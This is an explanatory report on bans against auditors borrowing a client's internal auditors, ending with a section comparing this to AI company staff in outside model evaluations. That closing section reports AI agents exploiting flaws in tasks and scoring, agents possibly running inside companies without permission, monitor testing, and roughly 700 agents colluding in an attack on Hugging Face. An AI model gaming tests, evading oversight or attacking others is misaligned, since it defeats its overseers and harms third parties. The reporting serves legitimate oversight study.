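
| Country | Audits that the ban covers | Component auditors abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Audits and reviews under Australian standards | Covered if they work under Australian standards |
| Luxembourg | Statutory audits under the ISAs | Covered if the group auditor relies on their work |
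| Netherlands | Statutory audits | Not mentioned in Article 9 |

The Luxembourg rule reaches furthest because it applies whatever standards the foreign auditor follows. The Dutch rule may be narrower. Article 6 of the NBA ordinance exempts relationships between the firm's foreign network members and foreign companies connected to the client from the independence chapter, if those relationships are governed by rules at least equivalent to the IESBA's Code. Since that Code allows direct assistance under ISA 610, a Dutch group auditor might be able to accept a foreign colleague's use of it, but the article doesn't directly address this case.

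The Australian text also leaves a gap. An American component auditor who follows American standards isn't bound by the Australian ban, but the Australian group auditor needs that auditor's evidence for an opinion under Australian standards. The AUASB's bulletin of May 2015 covers two such situations, both involving internal auditors' help with something material to the Australian audit. The AUASB states in a disclaimer that its bulletins are not authoritative guidance and don't amend its standards.

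### An Australian group with an American subsidiary

Suppose an Australian group owns a wholesaler in Ohio, and an Australian firm signs the opinion on the group's accounts. The Ohio audit firm normally has the wholesaler's internal auditors test 52 customer balances. The AUASB considers it essential for the group auditor to tell the Ohio firm early about Australia's ban on direct assistance, so that it can plan its work without that help. If the Ohio firm hears in September for a December year end, it can assign its own staff to the 52 balances. The audit then costs more, and the group auditor may discuss the change with the directors.

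A late instruction causes more trouble. If the internal auditors have tested the balances by the end of January, the Ohio firm may have to retest them with its own staff, or the group auditor may have to find other evidence, for example by writing to more customers. The firm can't call the results completed work, because it planned the tests itself.

The ban changes how an American firm audits an American company, even though no American rule requires the change. One justification is that shareholders of the Australian parent rely on a single opinion and can't tell which parts of the evidence came from Ohio. Another is that a group could otherwise avoid the ban by moving its accounting work to a country that allows direct assistance. However, neither the wholesaler nor the Ohio firm benefits from the extra hours, and the 52 balances may be no more accurate.

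A South African firm can lawfully use direct assistance when it audits a local subsidiary, but if the parent is in Luxembourg, the group auditor can't rely on that work. IRBA presumably had this in mind when it told auditors to think about clients in countries that ban direct assistance.

### An Australian subsidiary that depends on work abroad

In the AUASB's second situation, the Australian auditor audits a subsidiary and relies on work that others did overseas. For example, the group mentioned earlier pays all its companies' suppliers from a single office abroad. Suppose this office is a shared service centre in Texas, and the group's American auditor tests its payment controls with help from internal auditors.

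The Australian auditor has less influence here than in the Ohio case. The AUASB advises early "instructions" when the Australian firm leads the group audit, but only early "communication" when it audits a subsidiary. She can ask the American firm how much direct assistance it used and for which tests. If the internal auditors tested the controls over changes to suppliers' bank details, and those controls matter to her audit, she has to decide whether the evidence is good enough under Australian standards. If it isn't, she might test a sample of the subsidiary's payments herself.

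Her position is harder still if the client, like many businesses, pays a service organisation to run its payroll or computer systems. The service organisation hires an auditor to report on its controls, and its customers' auditors use the report as evidence. The Australian auditor has no contract with the service organisation or its auditor. The report may not show whether the service organisation's internal auditors helped with the tests, so she may have to ask. The AUASB recommends warning the client about this when agreeing the terms of the audit, because she may need the client's help to reach the service organisation's auditor.

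She then considers:

- the competence of the service organisation's auditor
- whether the foreign standards behind the report meet the Australian ones
- whether that auditor was independent under the ethical requirements that apply in Australia, and how any direct assistance affects the report's reliability
- how important the outsourced work is to her client's accounts
- the client's own controls, such as a manager who compares each month's payroll with the staff list.

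She may then rely on the report fully, to a lesser extent, or not at all. The AUASB was stricter in 2013, when it expected firms to identify evidence obtained through direct assistance and avoid relying on it. Giving her this choice is also hard to reconcile with the Australian reading of the ethics code, under which a firm that uses direct assistance isn't independent. If she applied that reading strictly, she would reject every such report. The AUASB probably avoided that conclusion because an Australian client can't make a foreign payroll company change its audit.

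When the AUASB discussed a draft in November 2014, it was concerned about service organisations and asked its staff to find out whether British firms were having difficulties with reports on them. The AUASB's *Board Meeting Summary Paper* (2015) records that the FRC knew of no difficulties, although respondents had raised the question in the FRC's 2013 consultation.

That answer is only mildly reassuring, because few British firms had completed a full round of audits under the ban by February 2015. Auditors who never asked whether a report involved direct assistance would also have had no reason to complain.

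### When the opinion changes

The use of direct assistance abroad doesn't by itself require an auditor to modify her opinion. She may have to modify it only if she can't otherwise get sufficient appropriate evidence on a material matter, which auditing standards treat as a limitation of scope. In the Ohio case, retesting the 52 balances would remove the problem.

If the gap in the evidence remains, the auditor's opinion depends on how much of the accounts it could affect. If the possible effects are material but confined to part of the accounts, she gives a qualified opinion, which in substance accepts the accounts except for the area she couldn't check. If they are material and pervasive, she disclaims, meaning she gives no opinion. Missing evidence on one warehouse's payroll might lead to a qualified opinion, while missing evidence from a service organisation that processes nearly all of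 a company's sales and purchases could lead to a disclaimer.

The AUASB's group audit standard, *ASA 600 Special Considerations* (2022), includes a model report with a qualified opinion for cases where the group auditor couldn't obtain enough evidence. A listed group would probably pay for a good deal of retesting to avoid publishing such a report, so the usual result of a cross-border ban is likely to be extra audit hours rather than a modified opinion.

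## Research findings and the renewed dispute over the ban

Much of the research on how external auditors use internal audit is about cost and time, and many studies count direct assistance together with completed work. Munro and Stewart (2010), in *External auditors' reliance on internal audit*, found only a few that separated the two. Combined figures are of little use for judging the bans, which prohibit direct assistance but still allow external auditors to use completed work. For example, Munro and Stewart cite a 2001 estimate that audit fees were about 18% lower when external auditors coordinated their work with internal audit. On a fee of £500,000 the difference would be £90,000, but the estimate does not show how much of that a company would lose under a ban.

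### Fees and delays

Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011), in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research*, used IIA data to examine the two practices separately. Where internal auditors gave direct assistance, audit fees were lower than expected from the company's size, complexity and similar features. This was not so where external auditors relied on completed work. Earlier studies of company data had mostly found either no link between internal audit's contribution and the fee, or higher fees. Prawitt and his co-authors suggest that those studies measured the contribution badly.

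The difference is plausible. If Farid, the wholesaler's internal auditor, spends a week in January matching invoices for the audit firm, the firm saves most of a week of a trainee's time, and the wholesaler can ask for a corresponding discount. If the firm instead uses tests that Farid finished in October, it has to evaluate his department and repeat some of the tests, so it saves less, and the client can't easily estimate the saving.

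The pattern is reversed for audit time, with reductions reported for completed internal audit work but not for direct assistance. Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014), in *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality and Contribution on Audit Delay*, studied 292 company-years from before American companies came under the internal control rules in section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Audits finished about four days sooner when internal audit contributed completed work. Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of internal audit research* (2019) puts the reduction at 4.1 to 6.6 days and reports no such reduction for direct assistance. *Internal Audit Assistance and External Audit Timeliness* also links help from internal audit to shorter delays, but for assistance in general.

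These results can all be right. Internal auditors do their own work during the year, so relying on that work leaves the external auditor less to do at the year end. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort*, which draws on working papers from one of the Big Four audit firms, supports this explanation. Where the firm relied heavily on internal audit, it moved some of its work from the year end to earlier months, without significantly changing the nature or amount of that work. With direct assistance, internal auditors perform the external auditor's tests at a lower cost, but the timetable stays the same.

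Pizzini and her co-authors also found that high-quality internal audit functions tended to contribute completed work, while low-quality ones gave direct assistance. An external auditor who doubts a department's own work is probably right to design and supervise the tests herself, though supporters of a ban could take it as a bad sign that the borrowed staff seem to come from the departments auditors have least reason to trust. The finding also suggests that a ban burdens companies with weak departments more, because strong departments can offer completed work instead. Marco van der Vegte of Deloitte had made a similar point about small Dutch departments.

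### What fees cannot show about quality

Researchers cannot judge the quality of an audit from a lower fee. The firm may have obtained the same evidence from cheaper staff, or it may have checked 12 of Farid's 52 balances when it should have checked 28. A client that bargains hard might also get a discount and insist on lending its staff, so lower fees could accompany lending even if the lending saved nothing. To measure quality, researchers would need to know how often companies later had to correct their accounts, or how often inspectors found faults in the audit files.

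Researchers could use the bans to test whether direct assistance affects the reliability of accounts. For example, they could compare British audits from before and after June 2014 with audits over the same years in a country that kept direct assistance, such as the United States. If British accounts became more reliable and American ones didn't, the ban might be the reason. None of the studies discussed here makes such a comparison.

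The ban's effect on British audits would be hard to measure well. Published accounts don't disclose which audits used direct assistance, so a researcher would need the audit firms' own records. Without them, she could only measure an average over all British audits, many of which had probably never involved direct assistance, and that average could easily hide a real effect. The FRC also introduced its new rules on completed work on the same date as the ban, so any change in British audits after June 2014 could come from either.

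### Whether internal auditors favour their employer

The dispute over independence depends partly on whether internal auditors judge differently when they work for the external auditor. Researchers could test this directly by giving internal auditors the same invoices to check and telling half of them that the external auditor was directing the work. The available experiments are less direct, but several test the pressures that the ethics code describes.

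Munro and Stewart summarise mixed evidence on self-review. In a 1985 experiment by Plumlee, internal auditors who reviewed a system they had helped design thought its controls were stronger, and criticised its weaknesses less, than those who reviewed other people's work. In 1992, Church and Schneider expected internal auditors to spend less time investigating irregularities if they had helped design the controls, but didn't find this. A possible explanation, which Munro and Stewart mention, is that the internal auditors knew their objectivity was at risk and guarded against it.

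Loyalty to the employer shows up more clearly in experiments about takeovers. In two that Munro and Stewart describe, internal auditors' judgements depended on which side of the negotiation their company was on. Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, later tested internal and external auditors in the same experiment, which concerned inventory that might have lost value. A buyer would like to write the inventory down and pay less for the business, while a seller would not. In a 2015 commentary, they concluded that external auditors had become more objective since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but internal auditors had not.

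Bias is easy to find in a takeover, because an internal auditor who advises her company in a negotiation may reasonably think that she is there to help it. Brody and his co-authors warn that external auditors may rely too much on internal audit if the same lack of objectivity extends to assurance work. It may not, since an internal auditor who matches invoices to delivery notes on the external auditor's written instructions has much less room to help her employer.

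Career prospects also seem to matter. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend a few years before promotion. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), 79 experienced internal auditors considered a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. In departments used as training grounds, internal auditors who reported to senior management assessed the risks more in line with management's wishes than those who reported to the audit committee. In other departments, the reporting line made no significant difference. However, internal auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, which didn't fit this pattern.

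External auditors appear to know about this risk. Messier, Reynolds, Simon and colleagues (2011) found that external auditors charged more to companies that used internal audit as a training ground, and considered those companies' internal auditors less objective, though not less competent.

Pay has a similar effect on fees. Journal of Accountancy describes a study of 183 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, 81% of which offered performance-related pay in internal audit. External audit fees were higher where this pay depended on the company's results, especially if it came as shares or share options. Audit firms therefore seem to price an ordinary bonus as a risk, although ISA 610 doesn't make them treat it as a reason to exclude anyone. (A fee correlation can't prove this, since companies that pay in shares may also be harder to audit.)

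Supporters of direct assistance could cite a laboratory experiment by Burt and Libby (2021), who reminded internal auditors of what their profession expected of them. The reminder led those who identified strongly with their employer to assess control weaknesses as more severe. Working under an external auditor for a few weeks might act as such a reminder, although Burt and Libby didn't test that.

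### How external auditors choose

For their own experiment, Munro and Stewart collected 66 usable responses from partners, managers and seniors at Australian audit firms, nearly all from the Big Four. Each participant read about a listed paper packaging company that had installed a new financial system. The versions differed in whether the internal auditors had helped set up the system and whether they were company employees or staff of an outside specialist firm. Participants then decided how far to rely on work the internal auditors had already completed and how far to use them as assistants, both for evaluating controls and for testing account balances.

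When internal auditors had helped to set up the system, participants were less willing to use them for evaluating controls, whether by relying on their completed work or by taking them as assistants, as auditors worried about self-review should be. Involvement in the system made no difference to their use for testing balances. But participants were more willing to take employees than outside specialists as assistants for that work. If independence were the main consideration, they should have preferred the specialists, who don't depend on the company for their careers. Munro and Stewart had predicted the result, reasoning that employees are easier to get hold of.

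The participants used internal auditors as assistants about as much as they used internal auditors' completed work. This is somewhat at odds with the AUASB's position, three years later, that Australian auditors had never been permitted to use direct assistance. Senior people at the largest firms evidently didn't treat it as forbidden when a researcher offered it as an option. The case was hypothetical, though, so their responses don't contradict the AUASB's impression that the practice was uncommon.

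When direct assistance isn't available, external auditors can still use work that internal auditors have already completed, but this has its own problem with objectivity. Pike, Chui, Martin and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with 107 experienced external auditors. Those who had helped to develop internal audit's plan thought the department more objective, relied on it more and repeated less of its work than those who had not. They still relied on it more after learning of a problem that the company's controls should have prevented.

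A firm that can't direct Farid may still influence what his department plans to test, and when. The external auditor may then check those tests less carefully than if she had played no part in planning them.

### What jurors made of direct assistance

Joe, Luippold and Sanderson ran an experiment on how outsiders view direct assistance after an audit has gone wrong. They described it in a working paper, *How Following Regulatory Guidance Can Increase Auditors’ Litigation Risk Exposure* (2018), and published it as *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?* (2021). The experiment tested direct assistance on its own, using 442 American adults who were recruited online and eligible for jury service.

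The participants first learned what auditors do and had to answer questions about it correctly. They then read about a bank that was suing an audit firm. The firm's client, Big Time Gravel, had overstated its stock of granite, the firm had missed the error, and the client had gone bankrupt without repaying the bank. Some participants read that the client's internal auditors had helped to test the stock, and others read that the audit firm's own staff had done all the tests.

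The researchers also varied the number of warehouses. In one version, all the granite was in a single warehouse, and the auditors tested 55% of it by value. In the other, it was spread evenly over 20 warehouses, and the auditors tested 11, which is also 55%. Eight senior people from multinational audit firms confirmed that the risk of a material error was the same in both versions.

Participants rated the auditors' negligence on a scale from 0 to 100, on which anything above 50 meant a guilty verdict.

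| Where the company kept its stock | Internal auditors helped | Audit firm did all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One warehouse | 39.56 | 46.58 |
| 20 warehouses | 51.73 | 41.23 |

With 20 warehouses, direct assistance raised the average rating by about ten points, a statistically significant difference. With one warehouse, the rating was seven points lower when internal auditors had helped, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The average across the two versions, weighted equally, was about 46 with direct assistance and 44 without it, so these participants had no general objection to the practice.

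Joe and colleagues attribute the result to a common mistake with numbers. People often feel that 10 chances in 1,000 are better than 1 in 100, because they notice the 10 and neglect the 1,000. Similarly, 20 warehouses seem to offer more opportunities for error than one, even when they hold the same stock. Before they heard about the lawsuit, participants rated the likelihood of an error at 3.53 on a seven-point scale for 20 warehouses and 2.90 for one. Those who thought an error more likely also found it less normal for a careful auditor to use the client's staff, and blamed the auditor more for doing so.

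This is unwelcome for supporters of direct assistance, because it helps most with clients like the retailer with 200 shops.

The experiment also partly tests independence in appearance, because the participants, like the ethics code's imagined observer, knew about the safeguards. They had read that auditors may use internal audit only if it is competent and objective and the risk is low, and that the audit firm had reviewed all the work. They were therefore better informed than most shareholders, but in the 20-warehouse version they still judged the auditor more harshly because of the arrangement.

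The result doesn't establish that participants thought the auditor had lost its independence. It held after the researchers controlled for how objective and competent participants thought the internal auditors were, so distrust of the client's employees doesn't seem to explain it. Participants also knew that the audit had failed and that a bank had lost money, whereas the code's observer has to judge an arrangement without knowing how it will turn out. Only 17% had any experience of investing, and investors might judge differently.

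Joe and colleagues expect that jurors would blame an auditor even more for relying on completed work, which the auditor controls less, than for using direct assistance, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a ban that moves auditors from direct assistance to completed work would weaken auditors' position in court.

### Brydon's observation about British auditors

In December 2019 Sir Donald Brydon published an independent review of the quality and effectiveness of British audits. The Chartered IIA's *Response to the Proposed International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) (UK) 5000* (2025) reproduces a passage from it on internal audit. Brydon had often heard that auditors found ISA (UK) 610 complex to follow, and he concluded that this had led to "very limited use made of internal audit by external auditors". He suggested reviewing the standard to encourage greater use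 of internal audit, as long as it was still appropriate. He also wanted the two groups of auditors to meet at the start of planning and share all relevant information.

The Chartered IIA cites this passage as evidence that the ban on direct assistance has discouraged cooperation more widely. Brydon, as quoted, blamed the complexity of the standard, which he described as governing how auditors use internal audit's work "without receiving direct assistance". He didn't ask the FRC to lift the ban. The institute acknowledges that his suggestion may not have been a formal recommendation, although its letter elsewhere calls it a clear one.

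The ban may still have contributed. An audit partner who knows that the FRC objects to using the client's internal auditors, but isn't sure where the prohibition ends, may decide it is safer to avoid them altogether. Even Accountancy Age overstated the ban's reach in 2013. A confused partner would probably call the standard complex, so the two explanations overlap.

American experience suggests that neither is a complete account. American auditors are allowed to use direct assistance, and their regulator has encouraged them to use internal audit where this doesn't weaken the audit. Yet Joe and colleagues report that many remain reluctant and do so mainly when the client presses them. Participants in a 2014 discussion between representatives of external and internal auditors said this reluctance had caused resentment between the teams. Joe and colleagues suggest that auditors may fear lawsuits,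 worry about their fees or doubt internal auditors' objectivity. British auditors could have the same concerns, which lifting the ban would not remove.

Silva, Inácio and Vieira surveyed external auditors in Portugal and Spain, two countries that the AUASB listed as prohibiting direct assistance. Auditors there can apparently still use work that internal auditors have already completed. The 149 Spanish respondents said that using internal audit reduced their planned hours and improved the audit, but didn't lower the fee. The 131 Portuguese respondents didn't think it had enough influence to affect the number of tests, the quality of the audit or the fee.

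If complexity is the main problem in Britain, the FRC could do a good deal without changing the ban. An auditor who expects to save only two days by using internal auditors' completed work may reasonably decide that evaluating it isn't worth the trouble. The FRC could help by giving examples of how much evaluation is enough for a small piece of work. If the ban is the main problem, clearer guidance on what it covers might also be enough. Neither explanation by itself justifies bringing direct assistance back.

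### The ban reaches sustainability assurance

The argument revived when the FRC adopted a standard for sustainability assurance, a newer kind of engagement in which an outside practitioner checks what a company publishes about matters such as its greenhouse gas emissions or water use. The practitioner need not be an accountant. In November 2024 the IAASB published an international standard for this work, ISSA 5000. It covers both reasonable assurance, the level that an audit gives, and limited assurance, which involves less work and supports a weaker conclusion.

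The international standard does not ban direct assistance, so the FRC proposed adding a ban in its British version, ISSA (UK) 5000, and asked for comments on this change. The draft extended the ban to component practitioners in a group engagement, so a British practitioner couldn't use the results if a colleague abroad had used the client's internal auditors for direct assistance.

Suppose the wholesaler reports its delivery vans' emissions, which it calculates from the diesel they burn. If internal audit has already compared the fuel records of 30 vans with the receipts, the outside practitioner may use those results, but she may not have Farid check another ten for her.

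The Chartered IIA replied on 25 July 2025. It supported the standard as a whole and didn't dispute that the practitioner should be independent, but it was concerned that practitioners would read the ban too broadly and stop talking to internal audit, which would lead them to repeat work and raise costs. It asked the FRC for examples of what was and wasn't allowed, and proposed adding a sentence that told practitioners to keep up an "open, constructive, and cooperative relationship" with internal audit and to share information regularly. Separately, it urged the FRC to review ISA (UK) 610, as Brydon had suggested.

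The institute had some reason to think that internal auditors could contribute. In its research for 2025, about a third of heads of internal audit named climate change, biodiversity and environmental sustainability among their top risks, and it forecast that more than half would do so by 2028. It also described how internal auditors at the bank NatWest had reviewed the data, assumptions and calculations behind the bank's part in a 2021 climate stress test by the Bank of England. They might well know more about such systems than an outside practitioner. But the NatWest auditors were doing their own job, so the example supports wider use of internal auditors' completed work more than it supports direct assistance.

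The institute's most useful request was probably for examples, because practitioners who want to comply with the rule need to know roughly where completed work becomes direct assistance. The institute pointed out that internal auditors already do preparatory and advisory work on sustainability reports before the outside practitioner arrives. If the practitioner mentions in September that the fuel records look weak, and internal audit then decides to test them, the tests are presumably completed work. They begin to look like direct assistance if she also specifies which vans to test and how to record the results.

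### The FRC's decision

The FRC kept the ban as its only change to the international standard, according to its *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2025), published on 11 November. It had received 25 responses: nine from firms, seven from professional bodies, three each from companies and representative groups, two from investors and one from a provider of assurance methods. Most respondents agreed with the ban because it matched the existing one for audits.

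This is a large change from 2012, when almost everyone who responded to the FRC was willing to accept direct assistance. Opinion may have moved towards the regulator's view of independence. But by 2025 British firms had worked without direct assistance for more than ten years, and following one rule in both kinds of engagement is simpler for them than following two. Support for consistency isn't evidence that the original ban improved audits. Two of the responses came from investors, whereas the list of respondents to the 2013 consultation had included no investor group.

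The FRC repeated that internal audit is not independent of the company. It added that allowing direct assistance might reduce the confidence that the engagement gives the market in a sustainability report. The FRC (2013) made a similar argument for the original ban, and it cited no study of what investors think either time.

The argument about confidence is somewhat stronger for sustainability assurance than for audits. British law requires many companies to have an audit, but it doesn't require sustainability assurance. A company that pays for assurance voluntarily usually wants to make its report more credible, so it has little to gain from an arrangement that readers might distrust. On the other hand, a company may go without assurance if the price is too high, and then readers get no outside check. Direct assistance could lower the price in such a case, particularly if the data come from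 many small sites.

The Chartered IIA got less than it had asked for. Paragraph A29 already explained that the ban does not prevent practitioners from using internal audit's own work, and the FRC amended it to refer them to the rules for doing so in paragraph 59. The change should reassure practitioners who feared that any use of internal audit was forbidden, but it doesn't explain how closely they may coordinate with internal audit before its work becomes direct assistance. In its reply to the comments, the FRC also did not mention the request for a review of ISA (UK) 610.

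The new ban is easier to avoid than the one for audits because using the British standard is voluntary, and the FRC notes that practitioners can already use the international version. A company and its practitioner who want direct assistance could therefore apparently choose the international standard and say so in the assurance report. The FRC relied on this freedom in its impact assessment, where it expected no additional costs from the British version because it was adding no requirements. That is true in a narrow sense, but a practitioner who chooses the British version and would otherwise have used Farid has to pay someone else to check the vans.

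ISSA (UK) 5000 applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners may use it earlier. For a company with a December year end, it normally first applies to the 2027 report. By November 2025 Australia, Mexico and Hong Kong had also adopted the international standard, ISSA 5000, and the FRC listed 13 more countries that were considering it. Eight of those 13, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, are on the AUASB's 2015 list of countries that banned direct assistance in audits. If they adopt ISSA 5000, they will have to decide whether to extend their bans in the same way.

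## How AI companies' staff take part in outside evaluations

AI companies also let outside evaluators check their work. These are organisations, separate from the company, that test its models (the trained software behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude) or assess its safety practices. Unlike auditors, evaluators have no uniform set of rules, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out, so no equivalent of ISA 610 limits what the company's employees may do for them.

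### What evaluators test and why they need the company

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help somebody hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. For both, the evaluator typically gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. A third kind assesses the company's safety procedures. The results may lead a company to add safeguards or postpone a release, but they are much less conclusive than a stock count. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results may mean little outside the test setting.

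Most evaluators are small nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Government bodies also test models. OpenAI describes its voluntary agreements with CAISI in the US and the UK AI Security Institute in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them.

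Once a company has released a model, an evaluator can often test it alone, as METR did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needs the company's help for three things:

- models that the company has not released
- internal logs, which record what a model did inside the company and often the reasoning it wrote out along the way
- specialised infrastructure, such as the code and simulated environments that the company uses for training.

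The company can largely decide whether to give this help. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who are given access often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

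### Four ways for staff to take part

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an unreleased model claims to have finished a programming task when it hasn't. The evaluator prepares 200 tasks, some of them impossible. Nadia, an engineer at the AI company, could be involved in four ways:

- **Supplied information.** Nadia sets up access to the model, exports logs and answers questions. The evaluator runs the tasks and judges the results. A retailer's accountants do much the same for an external auditor.
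- **Outside review of a company test.** Nadia's team has designed and run its own test and written a report. The evaluator examines the report and may repeat part of the test. This resembles an external auditor's use of completed internal audit work.
- **Borrowed staff.** The evaluator writes the tasks and the instructions. Nadia runs 80 of the tasks, or reads 80 of the results and marks the false claims, and the evaluator checks some of her marks. Only this arrangement matches direct assistance.
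- **Embedded evaluator.** The evaluator's own employee gets a desk and a login at the company and runs the tests there. This reverses direct assistance.

One engagement can combine several of these arrangements. If an embedded evaluator asks Nadia to mark some results, Nadia is borrowed staff for that task, regardless of where either of them works.

The hardest distinction to draw is between supplying data to the evaluator and working under its direction. An AI company employee who exports every log from one week is supplying data, but one who follows the evaluator's instructions to pick out logs that look suspicious is performing part of the test. Many requests fall between the two, because even a plain export requires deciding which systems to search.

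### What companies say their staff should do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, described its members' practices in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report lists three purposes for these assessments. In confirmation, outsiders check the company's own tests by repeating them or by reviewing the method and reasoning. In robustness assessments, outsiders use their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise or extra capacity for the company's internal assessments, whereas in direct assistance the company's staff help the outsiders.

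The forum expects companies to provide documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of a model, but only the minimum that the assessment needs. It doesn't propose lending staff, but it allows for "internal assessors" who are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the company's own tests. They would be an AI company's closest equivalent to internal auditors, though the forum describes them as carrying out assessments themselves rather than helping an outside assessor.

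In the report, the forum also notes that an evaluator may be unable to replicate a company's test because the company can't securely share the infrastructure. An engineer borrowed from the company could then rerun the test on the evaluator's instructions while the evaluator watched, though the forum doesn't suggest this.

OpenAI published its own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. Much of it concerns the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models and gives them the models' reasoning where they need it. It asks those who test capabilities to include at least one run through Codex, its own harness for programming work. The playbook doesn't describe OpenAI staff running an evaluator's tests.

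Even a company's advice can change a test result considerably. When the British institute raised the computing budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%. An evaluator who follows the company's advice on harness and budget therefore relies on its staff for an important part of the test, and may not know whether better advice existed. OpenAI's staff sometimes also contribute to the content of a test. In the institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI provided the harmful requests used.

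Judging the results can take more skill than running the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete programming and similar tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers disqualified the successes it achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring. An employee lent to an evaluator for that review would have much more influence than Farid had when he matched invoices to delivery notes.

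### Reviews of tests that companies ran themselves

METR has often reviewed a company's own assessment without designing the tests. In October 2025 it summarised its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for its gpt-oss models, and what OpenAI had done in response. The same month it published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. For that review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

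In reviews like these, the company's staff choose the tests, run them and extract the data, and the evaluator decides whether the conclusions follow. These reviews can be strict. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of another Anthropic report, on the automation of AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the sample size, the questions and how Anthropic had framed them.

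In METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, by contrast, METR ran the tests itself and OpenAI answered what METR called an assurance checklist. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI's staff supplied information rather than direct assistance, although METR's confidence rested partly on what they told it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

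Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents, programs in which a model works through many steps on its own, could start running inside one of these companies without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make the operation highly robust.

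Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR ran its own evaluations on these models. It also drew on public research and on an earlier exercise, initiated by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents. METR doesn't describe the companies' staff as carrying out its tests.

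METR sent each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the pilot without METR announcing it. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

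### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI tested whether AI agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

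OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators took no payment.

OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected the data that the investigators asked for. The data included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators were supposed to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They used the second visit partly to clarify how OpenAI had built the datasets. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had noted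 gaps.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to borrowing staff, because whoever builds a dataset decides, perhaps unintentionally, which transcripts the investigators will read. If the investigators had written the rules for selecting transcripts and had an OpenAI engineer apply them, the engineer would have been doing part of their work. But Wijk and colleagues describe a request for data and a response to it, which is better classed as supplied information.

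The three investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in usage credits and unusually high usage limits, so at least some of the agents apparently ran on OpenAI's models. This falls outside the definition of direct assistance because the agents are software, not staff. But the company under investigation supplied the help, and the agents did the investigators' work on their instructions. The report doesn't describe OpenAI's employees doing as much. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or short of key details.

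OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators had used more than a hundred in their private report to the company. The investigators also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on the draft. They stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to them. But they admitted that some of their decisions about wording and redactions reflected a fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

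### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should work.

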